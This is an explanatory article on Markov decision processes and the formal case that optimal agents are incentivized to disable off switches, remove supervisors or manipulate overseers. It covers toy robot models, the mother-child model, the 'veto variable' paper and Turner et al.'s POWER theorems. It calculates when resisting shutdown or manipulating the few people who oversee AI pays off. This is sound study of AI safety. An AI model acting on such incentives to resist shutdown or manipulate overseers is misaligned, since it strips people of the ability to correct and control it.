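# Markov Decision Processes and the Incentive to Disable Off Switches or Subdue Rivals

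## What a Markov decision process is and how it describes an agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world and receives numerical rewards. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and Ronald Howard worked out one of the standard solution methods while planning catalogue mailings for Sears. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The MDP is now the usual model for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from reward by trial and error.

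AI safety researchers use the model to formalize the question of whether a machine with no wish to survive can still have a reason to stop people switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an informal argument that it can on a slide in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot in this example places no value on its own existence. Russell wrote in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that death is "not bad per se" for such a robot, but it would prevent the robot from fetching the coffee.

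Steve Omohundro had already made the general argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims are convergent in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is his first example, provided that the agent's goal reaches some way into the future and the agent can advance it by continuing to exist. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without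 feeling a drive to do it.

These arguments leave open how large the effect is, including how many goals make up a "wide range" and what happens if resisting shutdown has a downside for the agent. Anyone who makes the claim using an MDP has to write down the numbers.

### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts, which textbooks write as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations the world can be in.
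- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Some authors attach the reward to the state alone.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay.

The Markov property is the assumption, built into T, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this assumption does not reduce generality, because a modeller can always expand the state to include the relevant past. For example, if it matters how long a robot has run since its last charge, the modeller can add the battery level to the state, which makes the model larger.

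A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Following a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and their discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is called the return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy.

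Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, and favours early reward over late. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Another objective for tasks that may run forever is average reward, the long-run reward per step. No finite stretch of the process affects this average.

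Values can be computed because the return has a recursive structure: the return from now is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Richard Bellman's name is on the equations that exploit this. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes the Bellman expectation equation, which relates the values of neighbouring states under some given policy, from the Bellman optimality equation, which does the same for the best achievable values. Writing V(s) for the best achievable value of state s, the optimality equation is

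V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a state is what the best action pays now, plus the discounted average value of where it leads. With T and R known, a computer can start from any guess at the values, apply the right-hand side over and over, and stop when the numbers settle. The optimal policy then takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum.

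Shutdown is usually modeled as a terminal state, one that the agent cannot leave. Definitions of a terminal state differ on whether it can have a nonzero reward, and this difference has large consequences. Murphy defines it as a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, require only that every action leads back to the same state, and they let that state have its own reward.

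### A coffee robot with two states

For example, a robot might have two states, ON and OFF. OFF is terminal, meaning the robot never leaves it, and gives a reward of 0. In ON, the robot has two actions. Working carefully makes one cup of coffee per step, for a reward of 1, and the robot stays ON. Working fast makes two cups, for a reward of 2, but with probability 0.2 the robot overheats and goes to OFF.

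Suppose γ = 0.9. If the robot always works carefully, the value of ON satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 1/0.1 = 10. If it always works fast, it stays in ON with probability only 0.8, so V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.8V, which gives V = 2/0.28, or about 7.14. Careful work is better than fast work, and the Bellman equation confirms that no mixture of the two beats it, because with V(ON) = 10, one fast step followed by careful work is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 9.2, which is less than 10.

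The answer depends on how far-sighted the robot is:

| Discount factor | Value of careful work | Value of fast work | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.33 | fast |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 7.14 | careful |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 9.62 | careful |

The best policy switches from fast to careful work at γ = 5/6. Careful work is also better under average reward, because it makes one cup per step forever. Fast work makes about ten cups before the machine overheats, after which its average falls toward zero.

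The reward function has no term for survival. The reward in OFF is 0, which is not a penalty, so OFF is worth less than ON only because the robot makes no more coffee once it is off. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy forgoes a second cup at every step to avoid a 20 per cent risk of ending up OFF. This is a minimal example of instrumental convergence. In the first row of the table, the same robot takes the risk because it gives less weight to later coffee. If the robot also had an action that disabled a switch, the same calculation would determine when that action was worth taking.

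### What the modeller decides about shutdown

The result for the coffee robot depends on modelling choices, one of which was to make OFF permanent. If somebody instead restarts the robot after a single step, fast work is worth about 16.9 at γ = 0.9, well above 10, and the robot has little reason to avoid a brief interruption. A modeller can also represent shutdown through the discount factor. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ = 0.9 describes a robot that expects to last about ten steps. An agent whose shutdown is modelled only this way cares less about the distant future, but it has no way to resist shutdown and nothing to gain by trying, because no action changes γ.

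The best policy also depends on the reward after shutdown. If OFF gives a reward of 0.5 per step, perhaps because the owner saves electricity, then OFF is worth 5. That is still only about half as much as ON, but fast work rises to about 10.4 and becomes optimal. The switch happens when the reward in OFF reaches roughly 0.44 per step. A reward of zero in OFF is not a neutral default either. If we subtract 3 from the reward for every step the robot spends ON and leave OFF at 0, careful work is worth −20 and fast work about −3.6, so the best policy is the one that leads to shutdown. Subtracting 3 in OFF as well would have left the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking depends on the reward after shutdown relative to the reward for continuing, so a claim that agents avoid shutdown is always partly a claim about how those rewards compare.

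The modeller also decides who counts as a chooser, and an MDP allows only one. If the 0.2 in the example were the chance that a person presses the off switch instead of the chance of overheating, every number above would stay the same. The person can respond to what the robot does, since T can depend on the action, but only by a fixed rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains what this omits. A human who presses the switch with some fixed probability, whatever the robot's plan is worth, is a source of random failure, but one who presses it because the plan is bad gives the robot information about the plan. The paper's game depends on that information. The choice matters just as much for a rival agent, because a model that treats the rival as a predictable part of the environment leaves out its aims and its ability to prepare for an attack.

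### What "reward" refers to

Writers on this subject use "reward" to mean several different things, and this causes some of their disputes about what the mathematics implies.

A reward function can be a modeller's description of preferences. In Russell's example of backgammon, the reward is zero until the move that ends the game, which gets a number between −192 and +192 depending on the doubling cube and the kind of win. These numbers can describe what a player wants even if nobody gives them to the player. Researchers can also infer a reward function from somebody's behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

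Engineers who train systems usually use "reward" to mean a signal. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes what it calls the standard model of AI, in which a designer gives a reinforcement learning system a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy. Once training stops, the policy can run without the signal. It need not contain any representation of reward, and it may be far from optimal.

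Reward can also mean a goal that the system itself holds and plans towards. One of Murphy's diagrams shows an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. A goal and a signal can differ even when they agree in ordinary use. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot that keeps a register of games won. If the robot's goal is a high number in the register, it can increment the register directly without playing chess, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games in the world. Robots with these two goals look the same as long as neither tampers with the register.

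Theorems about MDPs are about optimal policies, so they apply most directly when reward describes an agent's preferences and the question is how that agent would act if it chose perfectly. Predicting what a trained system will do requires a further premise, either that training on the reward signal produces a nearly optimal policy or that it produces a system with a goal and the ability to plan for it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they prove their results only for optimal policies and leave extending them to learned policies for future work.

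### What the plain model leaves out

The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the world still moves between states as in an MDP, but the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations and has to act on its beliefs about the state. Hidden information matters for off switches because a machine may not know what people want. In a plain MDP that ignorance makes no difference because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the candidates were the true one. POMDPs are harder to solve than MDPs, and Murphy describes exact solutions to them as "wildly intractable".

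Theorists model several agents with a stochastic game, which extends the MDP by giving each agent its own reward function and letting their joint actions determine the next state. An MDP is the special case with one agent. With two or more, an agent's optimal policy is not well defined on its own, because its best action depends on what the others do.

A harder omission to repair is that a real machine is part of the world it acts on. In an MDP, the states describe the world, while the policy and the reward function stand outside it, so no action can change them. Omohundro stresses in his talk that a real system stores its utility function (its ranking of outcomes) in hardware that it or somebody else could alter. A modeller can add a state in which the register holds a false count, but whatever chooses the actions remains outside the model. Even shutdown fits a little awkwardly, because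 the coffee robot formally still picks an action at every step after it enters OFF. The model represents shutdown only by making all those actions lead to the same state.

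## When a single agent gains by disabling its off switch

The coffee robot could lower its risk of shutdown only by working more slowly. Suppose that it also has an off switch, which a person may press, and an action that disables the switch for good. While the robot is running and the switch is live, it chooses between two actions:

- Work pays 1. After each working step the person presses the switch with probability p, and the robot goes to OFF, which pays 0 forever.
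- Disable takes one step and pays nothing. Nobody presses the switch during that step, and from then on the robot works for 1 per step with no risk of shutdown.

If the robot always leaves the switch alone, its value K satisfies K = 1 + γ(1 − p)K, so K = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it disables the switch at once, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step, so its value is D = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Working for a while and then disabling the switch cannot beat the better of these two policies, because a robot still running with a live switch faces the same choice it faced at the start.

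Multiplying out D > K gives (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 < 0. Only one root of this quadratic lies below 1, namely (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). Disabling is therefore optimal exactly when

γ > 1/(1 + √p)

For p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.76:

| Discount factor | Value of keeping the switch | Value of disabling it | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.00 | keep |
| 0.76 | 3.16 | 3.17 | nearly equal |
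| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.00 | disable |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 99.00 | disable |

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) derives the same threshold for an AI system that can "confront" the people in charge of it, either by disabling its off switch or by using force. Saklakov also concludes that almost every reward function favours confrontation, but this claim is stronger than the theorem by Turner and colleagues cited to support it.

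### Far-sightedness and the chance of shutdown

The condition is easier to interpret in terms of H = γ/(1 − γ), the value of all the work after the present step if nothing interrupts it. Disabling the switch is optimal when p × H² > 1. H is squared because a longer future gives the person more chances to press the switch and also increases the value lost in each shutdown.

A far-sighted agent can therefore gain by disabling the switch even when the risk of shutdown is small. At γ = 0.9, H is 9, and disabling is better once p exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent per step. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01 per cent. At γ = 0.5, H is 1, and no probability is high enough to make disabling better. Even if the person is certain to press the switch after the next step, the robot does no better by giving up its current reward of 1 to disable it. An agent judged by average reward should disable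 the switch for any p above 0, because it averages 1 with the switch disabled, but with a working switch it eventually ends up in OFF and its average falls to 0.

The threshold exists only because the robot loses a step of work by disabling the switch. If it lost nothing, any positive p would be reason enough to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a single action with value U. If a person lets the action go ahead with some fixed probability, then waiting for the person is worth only that fraction of U, which never beats the better of acting at once, worth U, and switching off, worth 0. They left the effect of a penalty for disabling the switch to future work.

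### The reward after shutdown

So far OFF has paid 0. If it pays u per step instead, the value of keeping the switch becomes

K = [1 + γpu/(1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − p)]

while D stays the same. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 this is (1 + 0.9u)/0.19, which is less than 9 only if u is below about 0.79. At u = 1 the robot earns as much off as on. Keeping the switch is then worth 10 and disabling it 9, since disabling costs a step of work and gains nothing. Above u = 1 the robot would do best to press the switch itself.

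As with the coffee robot, the incentive depends on the gap between the reward for running and the reward for being off. How large a gap the robot will tolerate depends on how much it values future reward. At γ = 0.99, with p still 0.1, it disables the switch unless u is at least 0.989. Removing the incentive by compensating the agent for shutdown would therefore require matching the two rewards almost exactly.

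If the reward is −1 for work and 0 for OFF, the robot prefers shutdown. Keeping the switch live is worth −5.26, disabling it is worth −9, and an action that led straight to OFF would be worth 0. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment, and for a related agent that knows its environment from the start. These agents use models in which the probabilities of the next observation can sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. The models assign no reward to death, but the agents behave exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative, but takes such an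 action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative.

Shifting the rewards changes the best policy, as it did when the coffee robot lost 3 for every step it spent ON, because the shift does not apply to the state of being dead. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, though they admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports a similar idea from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who would give an agent the primary goal of being switched off.

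The same assumption causes errors in ordinary machine learning. Programmers usually set the value of everything after the end of an episode to zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) argues that this choice is not neutral, because a zero makes every ending look bad if all rewards are positive and too good if all are negative. In imitation learning, where a system learns a reward function from demonstrations, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the resulting errors survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes an MDP with three states to expose them. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a terminal state and end the episode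 early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well on the second version and badly on the first, regardless of how well it has learned the task.

Formal results about shutdown often assume in a single line that every reward after shutdown is 0. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves from this assumption alone that an optimal agent avoids the action OFF whenever continuing has positive value.

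### Disabling that is costly, unreliable or partial

Disabling a switch might also damage the robot or use up resources, so Saklakov subtracts a one-time penalty C from the value of disabling. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, disabling is then optimal only if C is below 3.74 steps' worth of work. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the threshold rises to 48.75. No fixed penalty deters every agent, because as γ approaches 1, the value of disabling grows without bound while the value of keeping the switch levels off at 1/p.

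Saklakov represents an aligned agent as one with an enormous cost C, because it places a very low value on harming or disobeying people. This agent therefore never disables the switch. The hard part is giving a machine such a cost, which the model assumes has already been done.

The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability q, and consider γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 again. If a failed attempt only wastes a step and the robot can try again, trying is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.12. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, the value of trying is 9q, and q has to exceed about 0.58. The robot's incentive to try therefore depends heavily on how people respond to a failed attempt, provided they notice it.

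Sometimes an agent can only make shutdown less likely. The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied this case in 2024, with an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or raise that chance. Thorstad (2026) restates the central theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably lower the chance, and one with the opposite preference will reliably raise it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction, and is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. Because of that indifference, the agent loses nothing by interfering, so even a slight preference is enough to make it interfere. In the small MDP, interfering uses a step the robot could have spent working, so at γ = 0.9 it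 is worthwhile only if it lowers p from 10 per cent to below about 7.9 per cent.

Thorstad accepts most of the theorem's assumptions but notes that some natural replies reject the indifference assumption. An agent that disvalues tampering with the button in effect has a positive C.

### Tasks that end soon

A robot with an endless future has an unlimited amount to lose, but many tasks are short. Suppose the work stops after N steps and the robot does not discount. Disabling the switch then earns a total reward of N − 1, while keeping it earns (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, the expected number of steps before the person presses the switch or time runs out. With p = 0.1, the robot does better keeping the switch if it has five steps left (4.10 against 4) and disabling it if it has six (4.69 against 5). With discounting at γ = 0.9, disabling is better only when at least seven steps are left.

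Cutting the risk to a tenth lengthens the safe period by less than a factor of ten. At p = 0.01, the undiscounted robot already gains by disabling the switch when it has 15 steps left. As with H, this is because the expected loss for small p grows roughly with the square of the time remaining. A short deadline protects against this incentive only if it is short compared with the time it takes to disable the switch. If disabling took an hour and the task lasted two hours, the robot would have little to gain.

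For a robot to gain by disabling its off switch, its goal must also require it to keep running. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that an agent can sometimes delegate a goal or start an irreversible process that achieves it without further help. A robot that has already started a reliable coffee machine loses nothing if somebody switches it off while the coffee brews.

### A switch that people press only for bad behaviour

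In the calculations so far, the person presses the switch at random. A real operator is more likely to press it because the agent has done something wrong, in which case a well-behaved agent might have no reason to disable it.

To test this, suppose the robot can work in two ways. Good work gives a reward of 1 per step and never leads to shutdown. Bad work gives a reward of b per step, where b is more than 1, but after each step the person presses the switch with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.9, good work is worth 10 and bad work under a live switch is worth 5.26b, so a robot that cannot touch the switch does good work as long as b is below 1.9. If the robot can disable the switch, doing so and then working badly is worth 9b, which is better than good work once b exceeds about 1.11. In general, this threshold is 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, disabling the switch is optimal if bad work gives just over 1 per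 cent more reward per step than good work.

A responsive switch removes the robot's incentive to disable it when the robot would gain little from behaving badly. When the robot would gain more, it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody would press it if the robot behaved.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies an agent that has no action for disabling its off switch. An outside observer becomes more inclined to stop the agent as its objectionable behaviour accumulates, and termination gives the agent zero reward for the rest of the episode. The agent has to learn the observer's preferences from these terminations. The prospect of losing later reward gives it a reason to respect those preferences, but would also give it a reason to disable the switch if the model included that action.

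An agent can also learn to avoid the switch without learning to do its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with a supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid these stops, the lander stayed away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues got successful landings by combining the stops with an earlier policy that already contained some information about the task.

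### The mother-child model

A model published in November 2026 gives a closed formula for when an agent disables a supervisor that intervenes only against harm. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" towards people. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) asks how a machine could acquire such care, and has a "mother" network raise a "child" network in a small simulated world.

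At each step the child can do its own task for a reward r. People sometimes ask for water, and the child has to serve a request within two steps. Serving it earns the child a token of thanks, R. If the child proposes something harmful, such as carrying on with its own task when a request is about to expire, the mother ends that branch of the child's experience, and the child gets no more reward from it. Under this rule, which Balogh calls STOP, the child never gains by ignoring an urgent request, however large r is.

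Balogh then gives the child an action that switches the mother off. It uses up one step, after which the child can earn r at every step without interruption, so it is worth γr/(1 − γ). Let V₀ be the value of having no request pending, V₂ the value of a request with two steps left and V₁ that of a request with one step left. A child that keeps the mother on, works while it can and serves each request at the last moment has

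- V₀ = r + γ[(1 − p)V₀ + pV₂]
- V₂ = r + γV₁
- V₁ = R + γV₀

where p is now the chance per step that a request arrives, and not the chance of shutdown. The temptation is greatest when a request is about to expire. Setting V₁ equal to γr/(1 − γ) gives the threshold

R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

With γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8165. If the thanks for helping are worth less than about 82 per cent of a step of the child's own task, the child gains by switching the mother off. The threshold approaches 1 as γ does, so a very far-sighted child would leave the mother on only if it valued helping about as much as its own work. More frequent requests also raise the threshold, because they interrupt the child's own task more often.

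Balogh's simulations agree with the formula. With R at 3, the child should switch the mother off once r exceeds about 3.7. At r = 6, the children often did so in all five runs of each STOP condition. In a different regime, the mother corrected mistakes without ending the branch, and the children almost never switched her off. However, the mother was doing the helping and the children had not learned to do it themselves, so the training did not succeed.

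The mother-child model is a version of the responsive switch in which good behaviour reduces the agent's reward. The supervising mother never intervenes when the child helps on time, but the child still gains by removing her if the reward for helping is too small. Balogh's main construction is a veto that blocks actions harmful to the people making requests, however much reward those actions would bring. The veto does not count switching off the mother as a harm, and Balogh states that the care function "does not protect the supervisor". The results come from a tiny world in which the child knows all the transition probabilities, so the figure of 0.8165 applies only there. More generally, the reward for cooperating has to keep up with the reward for working alone.

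### Human override as a cost to any goal

*The Veto Variable* (August 2026) describes the incentive without reference to a particular task. Clark treats the human power to stop or redirect an agent as a discount d = vL on whatever the agent is trying to achieve, where v is the probability that people use the power and L is the expected loss to the goal if they do. In the small MDP at γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, an uninterrupted robot earns 10 and one with a live switch earns 5.26, so the discount is 4.74. Clark calls this discount "goal-independent" because it arises for any goal that takes time and continued operation to reach.

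The term suggests a broader claim than the argument supports, since the argument covers only goals that an override damages. This is the earlier gap between running and being off, restated as a condition on the goal. Clark concedes that with all its conditions attached the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning close to true by definition.

The paper is more useful on what an agent would do about the discount. It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the power, or remove them. For each alternative to compliance, Clark calculates the net gain as the chance of success times the discount recovered, minus the loss from the attempt itself, minus the chance of provoking an override times the extra loss from that override. The formula reproduces the earlier result for unreliable disabling. In that case, success recovers 4.74, the attempt loses 1, and a failure that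 leads to immediate shutdown loses a further 4.26. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the net gain is 4.74q − 1 − 4.26(1 − q) = 9q − 5.26, which is positive when q exceeds about 0.58.

Clark adds a loss that the small MDP leaves out. People supply an AI system with electricity, hardware and maintenance, and an agent that removed them would lose all of these. If the robot could earn only 0.5 per step without people, its uninterrupted value would fall from 10 to 5, below the 5.26 it gets by complying. Removing people would then be a mistake even if it took no effort and were certain to succeed. This protection is limited, because an agent loses far less by locking out a handful of operators than by losing humanity as a whole, and a more capable agent may need less help from anyone.

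The discount can also change sign, so that the robot does better by keeping the switch. Suppose that each working step goes wrong with probability 0.1, and that from then on the robot does damage worth −1 per step which it cannot stop by itself. If the switch is live, a person presses it as soon as the damage starts. The robot then goes to OFF as often as in the original example, so keeping the switch is again worth 5.26. Disabling it is now worth about 0.47, because nobody can end the damage. Clark excludes such cases by considering only agents that are "settled", meaning they expect that an override would neither correct their mistakes nor teach them anything about their goal. It is an open question how many real systems would be settled in this sense.

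Clark's most distinctive claim is that an agent that correctly values everyone's welfare has no reason to remove humanity, but may still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. If the goal adds up welfare across people, and manipulation harms only those manipulated, the harm counts for very little in the total. Clark estimates that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people oversee frontier AI, or roughly 2.5 in a million. On these assumptions, concern for welfare deters manipulation only when the agent would gain less than about that fraction of the most it could achieve. The headcount is a rough guess, and the calculation also treats the most the agent could achieve as equal to the population's total welfare. The calculation fails if other people are also worse off when a machine controls the overseers, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright.

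Clark doesn't estimate how much an agent would recover by manipulating its overseers, or how likely it would be to succeed. Without these numbers, the argument shows that reducing human control has some value for a settled agent, but not whether any way of doing it would gain the agent more than it loses. Clark says the argument therefore identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

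## Why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown

The calculations so far each used one reward function, and some of those functions favoured shutdown. Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals, so testing it requires a way to count reward functions. Turner and colleagues found one by fixing the environment and varying the rewards. They first released their paper in 2019 and published the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021.

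The result about shutdown applies to an agent that maximises average reward and could stay forever in at least one state besides the shutdown state. For any list of rewards, at least half of the ways of assigning them to the states make it optimal for the agent to end up somewhere other than shutdown. In many environments the fraction is much higher than half.

### Options before rewards

Turner and colleagues start from a rewardless MDP, which has finitely many states and actions but no reward function. They leave the discount factor γ as a variable. When they add rewards, they assign them to states rather than actions.

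Their running example has eight states. With simpler labels than theirs, it works as follows:

- From the start, the agent can go left to A, go right to B, or go to OFF, which is a terminal state.
- From A it can go to A₁ or A₂. It can stay in A₁ or move from there to A₂, but from A₂ it can only go back to A₁.
- From B it can go to B₁ or B₂. It can stay in either of them or move between them.

Nothing in this example happens by chance, although the theorems also cover random transitions.

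A policy determines how much time the agent spends in each state. The paper records this in a state visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, counting a visit after t steps as γᵗ. For the coffee robot at γ = 0.9, careful work gives 10 discounted visits to ON and none to OFF, while fast work gives about 3.6 to ON and 6.4 to OFF. The numbers in the distribution always add up to 1/(1 − γ).

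To get the value of a policy, multiply the visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results. If F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from state s, and r is the list of rewards, the best achievable value is

V*(s, γ) = max over f in F(s) of f · r

F(s) depends only on the environment and r only on the goal, so we can use the size and shape of F(s) to define exactly how many options the agent has. The agent has one possible visit distribution from OFF, two from A₁ (stay there or alternate with A₂), and three from B₁ (stay there, alternate with B₂, or move to B₂ and stay there).

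An option matters only if its visit distribution is non-dominated, meaning that it is strictly better than every alternative for at least one reward function and discount factor. Alternating between B₁ and B₂ is dominated, because the agent does better by staying in whichever state gives more reward. Alternating between A₁ and A₂ is non-dominated, because an agent that values A₂ highly can't stay there.

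Whether an option is non-dominated does not depend on γ. Given a reward function R and a discount factor γ, both γ and a new discount factor γ′ being strictly between 0 and 1, the reward function

R′(s) = V*(s, γ) − γ′ · max over a of the expected V*(s′, γ)

has the same optimal policies at γ′ as R has at γ. So if some reward function makes a far-sighted agent resist shutdown, another reward function makes a short-sighted agent do the same. The discount factor changes which reward functions lead to a behaviour, and possibly how many of them do.

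### How often an action is optimal

Suppose 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimality probability of action a in state s, written P𝒟(s, a, γ), is the chance that a reward function drawn from 𝒟 has an optimal policy that takes a in s.

In the running example, let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 0, only the reward in the next state matters, so left, right and OFF are each optimal with probability 1/3. For an agent that maximises average reward, only the long run matters, and the probabilities are 47.1 per cent for right, 29.4 per cent for left and 23.5 per cent for OFF. Right is more likely to be optimal than left because the agent can stay in either B₁ or B₂, but in only one of A₁ and A₂.

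These figures depend on 𝒟. If 𝒟 always selects the reward function that gives 1 in A and 0 everywhere else, left is optimal with probability 1. Anyone claiming that optimal policies "tend" to do something must therefore either defend a particular 𝒟 or use a formulation that works for every 𝒟. Turner and colleagues did the latter.

### POWER

The paper also measures how much control a state gives the agent. It adopts a definition from philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Since V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent can do by one reward function, its average over 𝒟 measures how well the agent can do by a range of them. Three corrections to this average give POWER:

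POWER𝒟(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from 𝒟, whose rewards must lie within some fixed bounds.

- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control.
- Multiplying by 1 − γ converts a discounted sum into a reward per step. Without this, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.
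- Dividing by γ undoes one step of discounting. With R(s) gone, all the remaining reward starts one step later and carries a factor of γ.

In the running example, with uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the results are:

| State | Average optimal value at γ = 0.9 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | POWER at any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| A₁ | 5.79 | 0.59 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) |
| B₁ | 6.50 | 0.67 | 2/3 |

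From OFF, the agent can expect a reward of only 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. From B₁, it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because it can settle in whichever of B₁ and B₂ has the higher reward. At A₁ it also has two states to choose from, but if A₂ has the higher reward, the agent can be there only every other step. This restriction reduces a far-sighted agent's expected reward more, so POWER at A₁ falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

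An action seeks POWER compared with an alternative if it leads to at least as much expected POWER in the next state. Because the definition compares two actions, there is no absolute line between power-seeking and other behaviour.

POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. It also differs little between states the agent can move between freely. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). Suppose a robot can switch itself off and its owner always restarts it one step later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, being off changes its POWER by at most 0.01. This agrees with the earlier result that the coffee robot had little reason to avoid a brief interruption.

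Empowerment is an older measure of control from information theory. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about n steps from now. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and that in some environments the measure keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even. POWER uses the agent's discount factor instead of n.

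Like optimality probability, POWER depends on 𝒟. If every reward function in 𝒟 gives reward only in OFF, then OFF has the most POWER.

### What "most" means

To remove this dependence, the paper compares each reward function with its permutations, which keep the same list of rewards but change which state gets which reward. The set of all permutations of a reward function is its orbit. If the eight states of the running example have eight different rewards, the orbit contains 8! = 40,320 reward functions.

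Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. Then f ≥most g means that, in the orbit of every reward function R,

(number of members with f > g) ≥ (number of members with f < g)

The definition extends to distributions over reward functions. Permuting which states get which rewards turns one distribution into another, and the orbit contains all the distributions obtained this way. Early drafts of the paper assumed that rewards were independent across states, but the final version does not need this assumption because the inequality has to hold in every orbit.

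"Most" has a weak meaning here, because a tie satisfies the definition. A reward function that is 1 in a single state of the running example and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight members, one for each state where the 1 could go. Right is optimal and left is not for three of them (B, B₁ and B₂), and the reverse holds for three others (A, A₁ and A₂). If the 1 is in the start state, every action is optimal, and if it is in OFF, neither left nor right is optimal. The count is therefore 3 to 3.

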